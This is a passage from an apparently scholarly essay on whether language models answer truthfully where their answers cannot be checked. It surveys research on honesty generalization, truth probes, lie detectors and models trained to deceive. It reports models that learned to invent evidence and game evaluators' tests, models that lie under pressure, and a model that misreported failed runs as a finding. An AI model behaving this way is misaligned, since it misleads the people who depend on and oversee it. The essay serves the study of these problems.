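We also have better reasons than Horky had in 1610 to suspect that a source's accuracy changes where checking stops. His suspicion rested largely on a false theory of the heavens, while the suspicion about language models rests on how developers train them, since training can reward an answer only as far as someone or something can score it. Galileo also selected his lenses, keeping the few good ones out of the many he ground. This could hardly have given him lenses that were sharp for towers and misleading for moons, because glass does not respond to what the light came from. Selection could more easily produce such a difference in a language model, because a model is made to respond differently to different questions.

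That weakens the most direct positive reason to trust a model's uncheckable answers, which is that the same weights produce all its answers, as the same glass produces all of a telescope's images. The same computer ran Volkswagen's engines in the laboratory and on the road, but it controlled emissions differently in each. Magnus's argument requires the same instrument to be *used in the same way*. Applying it to a model therefore assumes that the model handles checkable and uncheckable questions in the same way, which is what we want to find out.

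Not knowing how a model works does not by itself rule out trusting it. Galileo never published a theory of how his telescope magnified, and people came to trust it anyway. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that such systems often contain internal models that track real regularities and support reliable predictions, but that their understanding is only weakly unifying. The inference from the telescope's accuracy on towers to its accuracy on Jupiter relied on one set of optical laws covering both. If a network's competence consists of many loosely connected parts, success with one subject is a weaker reason to trust it on another.

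### A no-miracles argument for AI

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen replied that only successful theories survive competition, so their success needs no miracle. Putnam's defenders answer that this explains why the theories we still have are successful, but not what makes any of them succeed. Similarly, the fact that only great players reach a Wimbledon final does not explain what makes a particular finalist great.

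In 2024 Darrell Rowbottom and co-authors adapted the argument to AI systems by replacing "approximately true theory" with "system that accurately represents what its task is about", since a network contains no sentences that could be true. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a competition that compared predictions with experimental results, its typical error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), while the runner-up's was 2.8. They argue that AlphaFold 2 would be very unlikely to do so well if it systematically misrepresented proteins.

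They avoid a well-known mistake in the argument. Even if accurate systems usually succeed and inaccurate ones usually fail, a successful system may still be inaccurate if accurate ones are rare enough. So they use the share of all systems that succeed to estimate how many are accurate. Let *a* be the chance that an accurate system succeeds, *b* the chance that an inaccurate one does, and *s* the share of all systems that succeed. The share that are accurate is then

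(s − b)/(a − b).

About 25% of all systems and 75% of the successful ones are accurate when a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and s = 0.3.

This depends heavily on inaccurate systems seldom succeeding. If b is 0.25 instead of 0.1, only 23% of the successful systems are accurate. When "accurate" means accurate throughout and "succeed" means doing well on checkable claims, a source that is accurate only where checkable counts as inaccurate but succeeds as often as one that is accurate throughout. If all the inaccurate sources were of this kind, a and b would be equal, the formula would require dividing by zero, and we could not infer from the share of successful sources how many are accurate throughout.

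A human simulator is a further problem because its success is no miracle either. It accurately represents what its checkers believe. Rowbottom and co-authors acknowledge that it isn't always obvious what a system has learned to represent. For AlphaFold 2, the leading candidate is the shapes of proteins, since the competition scored it against measurements rather than opinions. For a model trained on people's ratings of its answers, the raters' beliefs are also a serious candidate.

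Rowbottom and co-authors claim only that the AI argument is as good as the traditional one, so a reader can accept their claim and still reject both arguments. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) moves to a weaker conclusion, using the weather-forecasting system GraphCast as its example. Predictive success supports only the existence of *quasi-representations*, internal items that would count as representations if they were about something. Both opponents of scientific realism and abstainers can accept this conclusion.

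### Reliable but not trustworthy

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) grants that generative AI is generally reliable, meaning it is right with high probability, but argues that we still should not trust it. He says trust requires *safety*, which means the outcome could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is reliable, but if a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump, it is unsafe and nobody should trust it.

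Knowledge also requires safety, according to Pritchard. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't know it, because the winning numbers could easily have been theirs. They can find out from a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard thinks language models' answers resemble the parachute because models are indifferent to truth. They usually give accurate answers because they imitate how experts respond, but they also invent facts and sources, which they usually withdraw as soon as a user points them out. So someone who believes a claim only because generative AI produced it does not know it, even if it is true. They can gain knowledge by combining the answer with independent support.

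This argument, unlike the abstainer's, also applies to answers that could be checked but haven't been. If a model's answers are unsafe, an unchecked answer gives no knowledge even when the reader could look it up in a minute. The argument is also about knowledge, not degrees of confidence. A person who doesn't *know* that a lottery ticket has lost should still be nearly certain that it has. In the same way, a reader could accept Pritchard's argument and still give an uncheckable answer a probability of 95%.

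Pritchard's verdict on generative AI as a whole also seems too broad. A model's answer about the capital of France could not easily have been false, but its answer about a private person's birthday could. Some answers would then be safe by his own definition and others unsafe, and users need to know which kind they have been given.

### What else abstaining would rule out

A person who consistently believes sources only where they can be checked must suspend judgment on much of what people report, as well as on the opinions of language models. Doctors prescribe strong drugs because a patient reports severe pain, though they can't compare the report with the pain itself. A mountaineer who returns alone may be the only person who can ever say what happened near the summit.

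The rule even covers our own memories. Diaries, photographs and other people confirm many of them, but most of what we remember left no other trace. Someone who remembers stopping to watch a heron while walking home alone would have to suspend judgement about the heron. Constructive empiricism doesn't have this consequence, because a heron is observable whether or not anyone can later check that it was there.

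The abstainer could make an exception for memory, because we form memories in much the same way whether or not evidence of the event will survive. This reason is good but imperfect, because looking at photographs refreshes the memories that we can check. But it is the kind of positive reason that Magnus asked for, and an abstainer who accepts it no longer objects to believing claims just because they cannot be checked. The remaining disagreement is about which sources have such a reason in their favour. A person might then believe a telescope's view of Jupiter, and a long sum from a program that uses one procedure for every sum. The same person might suspend judgement about a language model's account of why a medieval king changed his will, because raters could have rewarded that account only for sounding right.

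## Experiments on whether truthful answers extend beyond the checked questions

Experiments offer another way to decide how far to trust a language model's uncheckable answers. A researcher can train a model on some kinds of question and then test it on kinds that were not in the training. Paul Christiano proposed this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* in 2021, a few months before he and his colleagues published the SmartVault example. He asked whether a model trained to answer honestly where people can check would also answer honestly where they cannot.

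### Withholding questions from the trainer

Nobody can grade answers to uncheckable questions, so an experiment has to use substitute questions. In Christiano's design, the experimenter can grade the answers to every question but lets the trainer grade only some of them. The remaining questions stand in for uncheckable ones because their answers are not graded in training.

His main example is a model that has learned to predict text in both English and French but has seen few translations. The trainers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They have a grammar book and a dictionary, so they can reward correct answers about grammar and the meanings of words, but they cannot judge whether a sentence sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next French word. After training, bilingual speakers grade its answers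 about tone.

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but does not report it. Christiano chose questions on which the model already uses the relevant knowledge, so that a wrong answer would point to a failure to report it. Tone may be harder to describe than grammar, so he suggested testing two models on the same category, only one of which had trainers who graded that category.

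Christiano guessed that training on grammar and vocabulary would not be enough to produce honest answers about tone. He thought success much more likely if the trainers also rewarded *plausible* answers about tone. Someone who can't tell whether a French author is angry can still see that a dictionary definition does not answer the question. Such rewards would leave only models that tell the truth about tone and models that bluff well. Since the model already has to tell the truth about grammar and vocabulary, telling the truth about tone might be easier to learn than bluffing. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

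A reader who commented on the proposal put the probability of a negative result above 80%. The reader expected training for plausibility to produce plausible answers, which need not be correct. A model that was coherent but often wrong about tone would fit the training as well as an honest one, as would a model with any level of inaccuracy in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under every line of questioning takes a lot of work, so enough checks might rule out most ways of answering other than honestly.

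They also had different standards of success. Christiano wanted a method that would keep working as systems became more capable, which would require the model to report everything it knows. By that standard, a model that became somewhat more accurate about tone would still have failed. They agreed that even if the result were negative, AI systems might still help people check more questions, so that fewer would depend on generalisation.

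### Strong models with weak supervisors

OpenAI carried out a large experiment of a related kind two years later. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human trainer. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, on which it made mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. To find out how well the student could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

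(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the larger model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap, and one that copied its supervisor perfectly would have recovered none.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The first task was to answer two-way classification questions from 22 collections, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a text expresses a positive opinion. The second was to find the best move in chess puzzles, and the third was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

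| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Most effective remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification questions | Often about half, less with the weakest supervisors | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some stronger ones | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting people's preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further training on relevant text without labels |

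Students almost always did better than their supervisors, which is evidence that training on flawed labels can draw out knowledge the supervisor lacks. But recovery was poorest on preferences, the task most similar to how developers train models on human judgements.

The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they share a wrong answer on at least 10%. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the supervisor's labels more closely.

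However, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity for copying. This is encouraging for anyone worried about human simulators, but Burns and colleagues warn that people may be easier to imitate than small networks. A pretrained model may already represent the mistakes people tend to make because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing, whereas that training gave it little incentive to learn how a small network goes wrong.

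For classification questions, the remedy was an extra loss term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers better than it matched the labels it had learned from. The extra term works if the student's confident answers are mostly true, but it will also strengthen any misconception the student has from pretraining.

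*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account of these results. It proves bounds on the student's errors in which the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and it advises against training for too long. It also extends an earlier result that, under certain assumptions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

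A simple version of that result uses geometry. Let each possible set of answers be a point, and let its error be its squared distance from the truth. Suppose that the sets of answers the student can learn form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, and that the truth is somewhere inside it. The supervisor's labels are outside, because the student cannot reproduce all of the supervisor's peculiar mistakes. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the labels. It then follows that

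student's error ≤ supervisor's error − squared distance between the student and the labels.

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the squared distance between the student and the supervisor's labels is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. But if the student can reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, the labels are inside the region too. The student then matches them exactly, so the distance is zero and the result guarantees no improvement. In this picture, the student does better than its supervisor only because it can't fully imitate the supervisor's mistakes. In early experiments with different kinds of error, Burns and colleagues similarly found that students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

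### From easy questions to hard ones

A human trainer may be able to label easy questions correctly but struggle to label hard ones. On some specialised physics problems, even people with doctorates make mistakes up to 40% of the time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether correct labels for easy questions are enough to train a model to answer hard ones. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, trivia questions that combine several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade and the number of steps in the solution. Easy word problems took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven.

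They tested each model on hard questions after giving it labelled easy questions, labelled hard questions or no labelled questions at all. The share of the benefit that easy questions provide is

(accuracy with easy labels − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard labels − accuracy with none).

If a model gets 40% of the hard questions right with no labels, 50% with labels for hard questions and 48% with labels for easy ones, the easy labels provide 80% of the benefit of the hard ones. In the experiments, this figure was usually between 70% and 100% for models with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Easy labels could work better than hard ones when the hard labels cost more to collect or contained more mistakes.

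In many of these tests, the labelled questions were just eight or ten examples in the model's prompt. Ten high-school problems cannot teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge from pretraining, and that easy examples do this as well as hard ones. We would expect this if a pretrained model has a single picture of the world that it can use to answer many kinds of question.

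Their measure compares a model given easy labels with the same model given hard labels, not with the truth, so a model could get the full benefit from easy labels and still be wrong about most hard questions. Accuracy fell as questions got harder on all seven measures of difficulty. Easy labels may also become less useful when the gap between easy and hard questions is large enough, and the gap between questions people can check and questions nobody can check may be very large.

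*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that models trained to write solutions to easy problems often fail on hard ones, but that models trained to evaluate solutions do better. The problems came from a mathematics collection with five difficulty levels. Humans supervised only levels 1 to 3, and a model trained on those levels then judged solutions to harder problems. This approach could produce better results than training on problems and answers from all five levels.

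A likely reason is that a long proof uses the same kinds of step as a short one. Someone who can spot a wrong step in easy algebra may also spot one in hard algebra, even if they couldn't solve the problem themselves. Success at checking algebra gives much less reason to expect good judgements about why a medieval king changed his will, because an evaluator can't test arguments about that one step at a time.

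### Training on approval

The experiments on easy and hard questions used correct labels, but developers often have only the approval of people who may be mistaken. A model can win that approval by being convincing.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards meant to reflect human approval, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions about passages and 18 for the programs.

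The models had learned to support wrong answers about the passages with invented or carefully selected evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the tests evaluators thought to run but failed in other cases. These programs are nearly an example of output that is accurate only where people can check it.

A developer who looks only at approval would mistake this for progress. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They accept 60% of all answers, and two thirds of the accepted answers are right. If training raises only the acceptance of wrong answers, to 64%, people accept 72% of all answers, but only about 56% of the accepted answers are right, so approval has become weaker evidence of accuracy.

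The evaluators' time limit determined what they could check. Someone with a whole afternoon could have found many of the mistakes, and the experimenters had the correct answers from the start. The result therefore shows what happens when a model's trainers check less carefully than they could have. It is reasonable to expect something similar on questions where nobody could check more carefully, because training depends only on which answers are approved.

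*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) examines a different reason for false answers, which is that a model may not say what it believes. It measures this kind of honesty separately from accuracy, which is whether the model's beliefs are correct. The benchmark compares what models say under pressure to lie with what they say without that pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models at the time scored well on the usual truthfulness tests but often lied under pressure.

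Better knowledge therefore did not lead to better reporting. The result also shows that a model's answers can become less honest when the truth is inconvenient, even if they can be checked, since the testers could establish the answer to every question in the benchmark. A model with a perfect record on plain questions may still be unreliable when someone wants a particular answer, whether or not that answer can be checked.

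### Models trained to be dishonest

Developers who don't know which subjects a model lies about can only train it to be honest in general. A November 2025 Anthropic study tested whether this works on deliberately dishonest models, 32 of them according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, reports that general honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%, and that simple methods worked best.

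This supports the idea that honesty can extend beyond the questions used in training, because the training was not aimed at each model's particular lies. But more than a third of the answers were still dishonest, and a developer who didn't know what a model was lying about would not know which ones.

It is also hard to be sure that such models were lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* that a test of lie detection needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and that many existing models fail this requirement. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the words as a reflex. *Did you lie?* surveys seven families of publicly available models trained to behave dishonestly, and finds only limited evidence that most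 of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. If honesty training makes such a model say that the sky is blue again, the training may have retaught it the fact rather than stopped it from lying.

A 2026 experiment tested the reverse, whether false answers on one subject lead to dishonesty on others. The researchers had the model Qwen 2.5 32B guess the writer's gender for each of 400 blog posts and told it to commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time, sometimes after reasoning that pointed to the correct answer. They trained some copies of the model on false answers of this kind and other copies on true ones. Then they tested all the copies on unrelated matters, including 90 questions on subjects the Chinese state censors.

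Both kinds of training changed the model's answers about censored subjects equally. The researchers got the same result with another model, Gemma 3 27B. They then tried a more extreme version, in which they picked persuasive false answers and looked for signs inside the model that it held the correct one. Training on these false answers made the model's answers about censored subjects somewhat more dishonest but did not affect its results on *The MASK Benchmark*.

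A few false answers in one subject don't make a model dishonest in general. This is reassuring, but it also makes sampling across subjects less useful to a checker. If dishonesty about one subject spreads so little, we can't infer much about the model's other answers from finding it. Likewise, a model that is honest about everything we check could be dishonest about a subject we can't check.

### Telling the model who is grading

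Harris and colleagues tried more directly to get a model to answer better than its graders can grade. In their addition experiment, each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The rewards help explain why the experiment worked and how much can be concluded from it.

When a user gave a wrong sum, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for accepting it, where *s* measured how easily the evaluator could be swayed. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values were spread evenly over that range, accepting a wrong sum also earned 1 point on average, so training gave models without a description of the evaluator no incentive to be truthful. These models accepted 48% of wrong sums after training, compared with 47% before.

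A model that could read the descriptions had more information. In training, rejecting wrong sums earned more reward than accepting them whenever *s* was below 1, and the advantage grew as *s* fell. At the test, the description corresponded to an *s* of zero, which the model had never encountered. Models with descriptions averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 52% without descriptions and 48% when the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random. So the models went beyond their training, but by continuing a trend already present in it. About half of the evaluators in training had rewarded the truth more than agreement.

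Harris and colleagues' other experiment was harder in this respect, because no training example showed the behaviour they wanted. They trained the model Llama-3.1-8B on political writing from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each piece with its position. Then they asked for writing under the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An automated judge rated 65% of the results as even-handed, compared with 50% for a model trained on the same writing without labels.

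But before any of this training, the model scored 82% with the same instruction, though it also refused more often. The labels therefore prevented a little less than half of the damage from the biased writing. The model had already learned fairly well from its earlier training what unbiased writing looks like, and the new label let it use some of what it had learned. Because the judge and the model that wrote the training examples came from the same family, Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

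### Work that people grade by hand

Ordinary performance tests also provide a comparison, though nobody designed it as an experiment on honesty. Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can grade, and developers sometimes train models with those benchmarks in mind. The research group Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, such as designing charts and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the results were graded against the standards Epoch expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

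The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models fell short of the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The best results on easily graded tasks thus did not guarantee acceptable work on tasks that are harder to grade. The comparison doesn't show that ease of grading explains the difference, because Epoch's tasks also require more context and judgement than most benchmark questions. In the October tests, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Clearly defined tasks are usually easier to grade too, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

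The tests also measured the quality of work more than the truth of claims, but one failure involved both. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues caught the mistake by examining how the experiment worked, but a reader who saw only the finding could easily have believed it.

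Epoch's averages do not cover tasks that the models have already mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Questions that somebody could grade

The experimenters could report results only on questions that someone could check. Their experiments can therefore test whether models are accurate only where their trainers can check. The work on easy and hard questions counts against that hypothesis, because the models' answers did not become arbitrary on the questions their trainers had left out. The work has no bearing on the hypothesis that models are accurate only where at least one person can check, and extending the results to questions nobody can check would require the same kind of induction that led to the regress about training. Language models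 also increasingly recognise tests, so their answers to an experimenter's questions may differ from their answers in ordinary use.

Christiano thought that experiments could still tell us something about questions nobody can check. If we learn what determines whether honesty carries over to new questions, we can ask whether uncheckable questions differ in those respects. For example, honesty might carry over better or worse depending on how many kinds of question the trainers cover, or on whether the model already uses the relevant knowledge for something else. In the case that matters, he expected only a few kinds: questions people can answer quickly, questions that need careful thought, questions that only a very thorough analysis can settle, and questions that people never get right. A trainer could learn from the first two steps between these kinds before attempting the last.

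Even when an experiment withholds an answer from the trainer, the model can still learn it in pretraining from the many explanations people have written of college physics and French sentences. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and warn that it may make knowledge artificially easy to draw out in their experiments. Christiano had the same concern about his translation example. Honest answers about French are common in the training text, while convincing bluffs are rare, so honesty may be easier to learn. On a subject that no human understands, the training text would contain neither.

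He suggested avoiding this with a system that learns a game, such as StarCraft, without reading anything about it. Trainers could teach it to answer some kinds of question about what is happening in the game, and experimenters could then test it on others. Experts could grade its answers, but the system could not have copied them from human writing. This would more closely match knowledge that a model has acquired by itself, though it would still be limited to questions whose answers experts can grade.

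Experimenters also use the correct answers while developing a method. Burns and colleagues repeatedly compared their student models' answers with the correct ones, and set aside their largest model and about half of the classification tasks to limit the effect of doing so. They learned from these comparisons that no remedy worked best on every task. Rewarding confidence helped with most classification tasks but made some results worse, and the chain of models that helped with chess did not help predict preferences. Stopping training at the right moment would have improved the results, but they needed the correct answers to identify that moment. A developer whose questions nobody can check would have to choose a remedy and a stopping point by guessing which of these tasks the questions most resemble.

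## Whether a model's internal states can decide the question

"Accurate throughout" and "accurate only where checkable" predict the same answers to every question anyone can grade, but they may predict different calculations. In emissions tests on rollers, Volkswagen's cars gave the same readings as clean cars, but anyone who could read the engine software would have found the instructions for recognising a test. Researchers who have a language model's weights can record every number it computes, even while it answers a question nobody can check, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean. The proof by Friedl and colleagues that feedback cannot guarantee honesty covers only feedback on behaviour, and they suggest feedback based on a model's internal states as future work.

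### Training a probe

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers called *activations*. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studied a version of the Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per word at each layer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. To train one to recognise truth, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its activations at the end of each statement. Most probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability:

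p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − m))).

Here h is the list of activations, m is its average over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. A sum of 2 gives a probability of 88% that the statement is true, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. Training changes only w, not the model. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction* if true and false statements lie at opposite ends of it.

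The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that always ranks falsehoods above truths gives 0. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on 1,116 simple statements about cities and tested it on 478 others, and its AUROC was close to 1 even in early layers. Such a score shows that the activations carry information that correlates with truth in these statements, but not that the model uses this information when it answers or that the correlation would hold for other statements.

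### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

To test probes on false answers, researchers need models that give wrong answers despite having the information to give right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 of them by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 collections of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, models trained on addition problems accepted sums whose first digit was one too high, and models trained on questions about regional capitals picked the most populous city. These models resemble a source that is accurate only on claims that can be checked, except that their accuracy depends on the name in the prompt instead of on whether the claim can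 be checked.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They point out that such a probe might learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two are the same for Alice. On Bob's questions, probes on the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, while some on later layers tracked the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

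In a harder test, the experimenters trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that learned Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's correct answers, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions did almost as well as the equivalent probe for Alice's, so the models had kept the information about the right answer while giving the wrong one.

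Mallen and colleagues also built a detector without examples of Bob's errors. They recorded how probes at every layer scored Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the pattern for each new question departed from the usual one. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. These detectors did less well on the collections where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that they were not just detecting his name. A checker could use this method on uncheckable questions because it does not require the right answers. But the checker would have to decide how unusual a pattern must be to cause concern, and an honest answer to an unfamiliar question might also look unusual.

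These results are encouraging for cases where a source has the right answer but gives a different one. However, the experimenters added Bob's errors to models that had already learned a great deal from pretraining. If a model has never learned the answer to an uncheckable question, a probe cannot recover it. Mallen and colleagues also used the correct answers to Bob's questions to determine that the middle layers were more trustworthy than the later ones.

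### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on labels can inherit the mistakes of the people who wrote them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a probe to assign each version a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. The training loss for each question was therefore

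[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

These probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across ten collections of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

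Two groups of critics replied in 2023. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the method sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any rule for assigning "yes" or "no" to questions can achieve a perfect loss. A probe can give probability 1 to the answer the rule assigns and 0 to the other, which makes both terms of the loss zero. This works for "give the correct answer" and also for "give the correct answer if the question is checkable and the wrong answer otherwise". As with Goodman's emeralds, the proof does not determine which rule a learner will choose, which Farquhar and colleagues note depends on inductive bias.

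Their experiments showed that the choice could easily go wrong. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, the probes did no better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and many had learned to tell the two words apart instead. In another experiment, the prompt described a character who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but right answers about everything else. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method reproduced her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Those probes would have seemed accurate if tested only on animals and films.

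Mallen and colleagues also found that the method recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. This is a practical disadvantage, because the main attraction of a method without labels is that people can train it on questions they cannot answer.

### Whether truth directions transfer

Most later work has trained probes on labelled statements and tested them on other kinds. Simple number comparisons provide a natural counterpart of "grue". Suppose every training statement has the form "sixty is larger than fifty". Such a statement is true exactly when its first number is larger, so a probe could learn to detect either truth or a larger first number. No statement of the form "fifty is smaller than sixty" has both properties.

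*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published results for such probes with what a classifier could predict from wording alone. Probes trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" were right only 7% of the time for one Llama 2 model and 55% for a bigger one. We would expect a score of 7% from a probe that had learned to detect whether the first number was larger. Training on both forms ruled out one wrong interpretation, and the probes were then 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, compared with 49% for the classifier that used only wording.

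Negation causes similar errors. The probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but ranked them well in the middle layers. Statements that required counting were harder. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on one-step sums also did badly on sums with more steps. Mallen and colleagues' probes generalized better to hard questions, perhaps because those questions mostly involved larger numbers or less familiar facts, not extra steps.

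*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers used statements that were true by definition, empirically, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history, though it used a small model and only 12 facts in each subject.

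But the probes failed when a model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again, adding that the user had relevant expertise and believed a particular answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 for detecting when the model had switched to the user's answer. Probes transferred better between factual truth and this kind of lying in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it. The training that rewards a model for pleasing its raters may therefore also make this kind of falsehood harder for an ordinary truth probe to detect.

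A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them, so the activations did contain a general truth direction. But Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of each kind to find it, and nobody can label uncheckable claims.

### Lie detectors and activation oracles

Researchers can ask a model whether it lied instead of reading its activations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from models in 12 settings, comparing answers with and without pressure as *The MASK Benchmark* does. They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?". Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie it included, but the models reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

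Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to say why it gave an answer. In one of their settings, a model chooses an answer because the prompt marks it with a star, then gives an explanation that does not mention the star. If the process that produces the explanation has no information about the star's effect, the model is not concealing anything, and training cannot teach it to report the cause.

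Activations might contain information that the model cannot report, but detectors that use them have had trouble too. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, two of which were activation probes. On 31 models that were lying in response to prompts, all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide their beliefs, both probes did much worse. The only detector that still worked well was a judge that read the models' written reasoning, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag a false answer that the model believes.

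An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by training a copy of the model they wanted to study on about a million examples. In each example, they inserted activations into the oracle's calculations at marked places in a prompt and asked a question such as "Is this statement true?". The oracle closely resembles the reporter in the SmartVault example.

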